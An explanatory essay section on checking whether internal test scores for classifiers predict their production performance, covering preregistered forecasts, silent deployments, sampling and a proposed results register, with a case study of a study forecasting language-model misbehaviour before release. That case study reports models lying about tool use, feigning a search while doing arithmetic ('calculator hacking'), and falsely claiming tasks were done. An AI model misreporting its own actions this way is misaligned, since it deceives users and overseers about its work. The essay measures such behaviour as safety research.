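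A hospital cannot withhold treatment to find out whether a warning was right, and an AI company cannot answer requests for help with weapons to see what users do. But a hospital can first run a new classifier without showing staff its alerts, as some did with the sepsis model, and compare its warnings with what happens under ordinary care. Once doctors start acting on the alerts, the records alone don't show whether a patient stayed well because of the warning or because it was a false alarm.

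## What study would settle the question?

An organisation can use its internal score to write down a forecast of its classifier's production performance, check the forecast against live data, and learn within months whether the score is predictive for that classifier. One organisation's result, however well measured, is a single case, so finding out whether internal scores predict production performance in general requires results from many organisations, including those with nothing surprising to report.

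### Writing down the forecast

The organisation should record a checkable forecast before anyone sees a production label. The forecast should include a measure, a threshold, a period and a margin of error, such as a recall of 94%, within 3 points, on comments posted in March. The organisation should also rank the candidate classifiers by expected performance and name the subgroups it will report, because a team that picks subgroups afterwards can nearly always find one where the classifier did badly.

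The internal score also needs a rival forecast to beat. The simplest rival is that nothing changes, meaning that the new classifier will do as well in production as the last one did. Suppose the last classifier had a recall of 86% internally and 75% in production, and the new one has a recall of 94% internally:

| Forecast | Expected production recall |
|---|---|
| The internal score carries over | 94% |
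| Nothing changes from the last classifier | 75% |
| The last production result plus the internal gain | 83% |

If production recall is 82%, the internal score predicted the level of recall poorly, but most of the eight-point internal gain carried over to production. If it is 76%, the gain was largely confined to the test set, and the team could have made a better forecast by ignoring the test. To tell 75% from 83%, the organisation needs a margin of error below four points.

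Preregistration, or recording the analysis in advance, also stops a team from choosing the most flattering calculation once it has the data. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used it for a detector of AI output in which an internal error has turned into fluent but false text. The detector raised no alarms in 12 days of active use, so its precision was zero divided by zero. Wu admits to a strong temptation to report 100% precision, but the preregistered rules required reporting it as undefined.

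### Running the classifier silently

In a silent or shadow deployment, the new classifier receives live inputs and the organisation stores its answers, but the existing system still makes the decisions. Several candidates can run on the same inputs at once. They should receive those inputs before the existing filter removes anything, or the test will leave out everything that filter catches.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test of this kind at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, when each heart patient was admitted, a model predicted how long they would stay. The hospital hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them every month with the actual lengths of stay, covering 1,052 admissions. Labelling was easy here because every patient's length of stay becomes known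 without anyone having to judge it.

A silent run can expose faults that a small test set misses. Wu's detector had raised no false alarms on four harmless examples, which is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 53%. On its first live run, it flagged repeated star ratings that about ten sources used legitimately. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the detector then ran silently for 26 days without an alarm.

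The recording can also fail. Wu found that the detector's software tests had been adding invented results to the production record for about two months. The setting meant to switch the detector from silent to active use had also never been connected. An organisation can catch such faults by sending a few known inputs through the live system and checking that the right answers appear in the record.

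Many silent runs do not measure accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a filter run silently on production traffic flagged 0.05% of it, but that rate does not show how many flags were right or what the filter missed. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the trials reported measures such as AUC and recall, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against the truth in the clinic where it ran.

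Silent running also cannot show how people respond to the classifier. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can test diagnostic performance on incoming cases but cannot directly establish whether pathologists save time. It also cannot show how people reword abusive comments to get past a filter, because they have no reason to do so until the filter starts blocking them. The organisation therefore needs to repeat the measurement after release.

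### Sampling and labelling the live inputs

The organisation then draws a weighted random sample of the live inputs, as in the previous section. Production data are not enough without this sampling. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) simulated a company choosing its next model, partly from data gathered while an earlier model was running. The model that scored best on those biased data consistently did worse than the models chosen by other methods.

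Annotators should label the sample under the same written policy as the internal test set, without seeing any classifier's verdict. The way annotators interpret the policy may have changed since the test set was labelled. To measure this, the organisation can mix a few hundred old test items into the new batch without marking them. If annotators label 6% of these items differently than before, part of any gap between the internal and production scores may come from the labels rather than the classifier.

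### Which results would count for and against

The organisation should decide beforehand how large a gap between internal and production recall it can tolerate, as in the non-inferiority test described earlier, because finding no significant gap does not show that the internal score was right. Suppose it sets the limit at 5 points, internal recall is 94% with a margin of error of 1 point, and production recall has a margin of 3 points. The margin for the gap is √(1² + 3²), or 3.2 points. A production recall of 93% would support the internal score, because the gap would be at most 4.2 points. A recall of 82% would count against it. A recall of 90% would be inconclusive, because the gap could be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.2 points.

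| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The internal score predicts the level | The whole interval for the gap is within the limit | The whole interval is beyond the limit |
| The internal test adds information | Forecasts that use it beat "nothing changes" over several releases | "Nothing changes" does as well or better |
| The internal score predicts the ranking | The internal winner also leads on live inputs by more than the margin | Another candidate leads by more than the margin |
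| Subgroup scores carry over | The gap for each named subgroup is within its limit | The gap for a named subgroup is beyond its limit |

Testing the ranking takes fewer labels when all the candidates run on the same inputs, because only the inputs on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose that on 2,000 live inputs, classifier A alone is right on 70 and classifier B alone on 40. A's accuracy is 1.5 points higher, with a margin of error of ±1.0 points. If each had run on its own sample of 2,000 and both were about 90% accurate, the margin would have been ±1.9 points, too wide to show that A was better.

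One success could be luck, so an organisation needs about five releases before even a perfect record for one forecasting method is convincing. If two methods were equally good, each would still have a 1 in 32 chance of being the more accurate one in all five. The organisation should also keep measuring each classifier after release, because its performance may match the forecast in the first month and decline later.

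### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published example. Researchers at OpenAI used real traffic to forecast how often a new language model would misbehave in ChatGPT, as judged by automated graders, and checked the forecasts after release. The study forecast a language model's behaviour rather than a classifier's accuracy.

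The method, Deployment Simulation, starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing hateful content. The share of replies with each label became the forecast. After release, the same graders labelled the new model's real replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers registered only the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance.

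OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error is a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure is 15, and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as a naive forecast that reused the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. The published rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better, and the results did not support it.

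They also compared simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn its results into forecasts, they fitted a line relating each earlier model's test failures to its production rate. This was possible for nine of the 20 behaviours. The comparison went through three versions:

| Share of behaviours on which simulation was more accurate | Registered 6 March, before release | Revised 20 April, before the team saw outcomes | After correcting errors |
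|---|---|---|---|
| Against "nothing changes" | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) |
| Against Challenging Prompts | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if simulation were no better. The advantage over Challenging Prompts was clearest in the April version, which used an improved simulation. The researchers then found a mistake in their Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it improved them. They had also copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the naive forecast look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues publish all three versions and state that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The registered versions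 let readers see how much the result changed.

Simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of a behaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test, so the test could not predict any change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine. Simulation is therefore most useful for large changes, though nobody can be sure before release which changes will be large.

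### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because the simulation differed from the real service or because users' prompts had changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. This removed the change in prompts, so any remaining difference from the live rates came from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changed prompts, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to these prompts with its simulated replies to prompts from GPT-5.2's users.

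The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The naive forecast of 11.0 was off by a factor of about three. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation's software differed from the live system's, and they have since addressed this.

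OpenAI has since applied the method to coding agents. Its safety report on GPT-6 Astra includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

A team testing a classifier can separate the causes of error in a similar way, by running its test copy on stored live inputs and comparing the answers with those of the live system. If the answers differ, the two systems may be cropping images or shortening long texts differently. Once that is fixed, any remaining gap between test and production accuracy comes from the inputs or the labels.

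The automated grading is harder to apply to classifiers. The same graders judged the simulated and real replies, so the forecast would look accurate even if they missed half of all lies in both. That may be acceptable for tracking changes in a model's behaviour, but measuring a classifier's accuracy requires correct labels, so people have to check at least a sample. A classifier is otherwise easier to test, because it can run directly on real inputs and nobody has to simulate the rest of a conversation.

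### Can outsiders make the same forecast?

Outside researchers rarely have recent production data. To test whether public data could replace it, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

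Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. For each of 18 behaviours, they ranked the models by WildChat rate and by production rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours most relevant to AI agents, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task. WildChat has few examples of agent work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

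Public data can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of how models compare in ordinary chat. But only OpenAI had the production rates needed to calculate these errors. A researcher who tests another company's filter on public data cannot tell whether the estimate is off by a factor of 2 or a factor of 40.

### Why published cases cannot answer the general question

Averaging the gaps between internal and production performance in published studies would not show how well internal scores usually predict production performance, because some results are more likely to be published than others. Researchers are more likely to write a paper about deepfake detectors that drop to chance accuracy on real content than about a filter that did about as well as expected. Companies can bias the average in the other direction, because they have little reason to announce that their own products failed.

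Publication bias is large in fields where researchers have measured it. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. It also cites *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow, 93% of which claimed to beat standard methods. The review concludes that many negative results either go unpublished or appear in print as positive ones.

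Selective publication can create a gap between published and production accuracy even when production data are no different from test data. Suppose many teams build classifiers with a true accuracy of 80%, test them on 100 examples each, and publish only scores above 84%. The standard error is 4 points, so the published scores average about 86%. Anyone who tests these classifiers on new data from the same source will measure an accuracy of about 80%, and may blame distribution shift for the six-point drop.

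In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) found that accuracy falls as samples grow in published studies on diagnosing brain disorders, although larger samples should give equal or better accuracy. They attribute the decline to publication bias and overfitting, and use a model to try to correct for both. They estimate that accuracy levels off at 88% for Alzheimer's disease, close to the 91% in a later study of more than 85,000 cases. For autism they estimate 87%, with a range of 80% to 93%, but a study of about 1,000 cases found 75%. Statistical correction is therefore an unreliable substitute for the unpublished results.

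None of these studies measured bias in comparisons between internal and production scores, so even the direction of that bias is uncertain. Companies also withhold the figures that would help. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control system that ran in two online services for several months. For compliance reasons, the paper omits absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals from the live results, and it presents those results as confirmation that the system works rather than a measurement of how well.

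### A register of paired results

To answer the general question, researchers would need a register that organisations join before they know their results. Each participant would enter every classifier it releases during, say, two years, along with its forecast, and report the production result whether or not it was interesting. The entries would need enough detail for others to recalculate the comparison:

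| Information in each entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct and incorrect answers for each class on the internal test set | Calculating accuracy, precision and recall at any base rate |
| The same counts from a weighted random sample of production | Measuring the gap and its margin of error |
| How the organisation chose and labelled its test examples, and when | Finding out which kinds of test set predict well |
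| Production results for the previous classifier | Comparing the forecast with "nothing changes" |
| Internal and silent-run results for rejected candidates | Testing whether rankings carry over |
| Results for subgroups named in advance | Checking whether a good average hides weak groups |

Companies could submit these counts without sharing users' messages or patients' records, and an independent body could publish the results without naming the companies.

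The most important result would be how much the gap between internal and production accuracy varies, rather than its average. If production accuracy were always five points below internal accuracy, internal scores would be excellent predictors, because everyone could subtract five. They would be poor predictors if individual gaps ranged from ten points up to ten points down, even if the average gap were zero. Researchers would also have to remove the variation from sampling error alone and report the results separately for fields as different as medicine and content moderation.

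About 100 independent releases would be enough to estimate the share of forecasts that came true, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. But releases from the same company tend to be similar, so 100 releases from five companies would be much weaker evidence about other companies.

Registration in advance also shows which results are missing. Suppose organisations register 100 releases and publish results for 70, of which 56 meet their forecasts. The success rate among published results is 80%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 56%, if all 30 missing forecasts failed, to 86%, if they all succeeded. The register would still not cover organisations that never joined, and those that volunteer probably test their classifiers more carefully than most.
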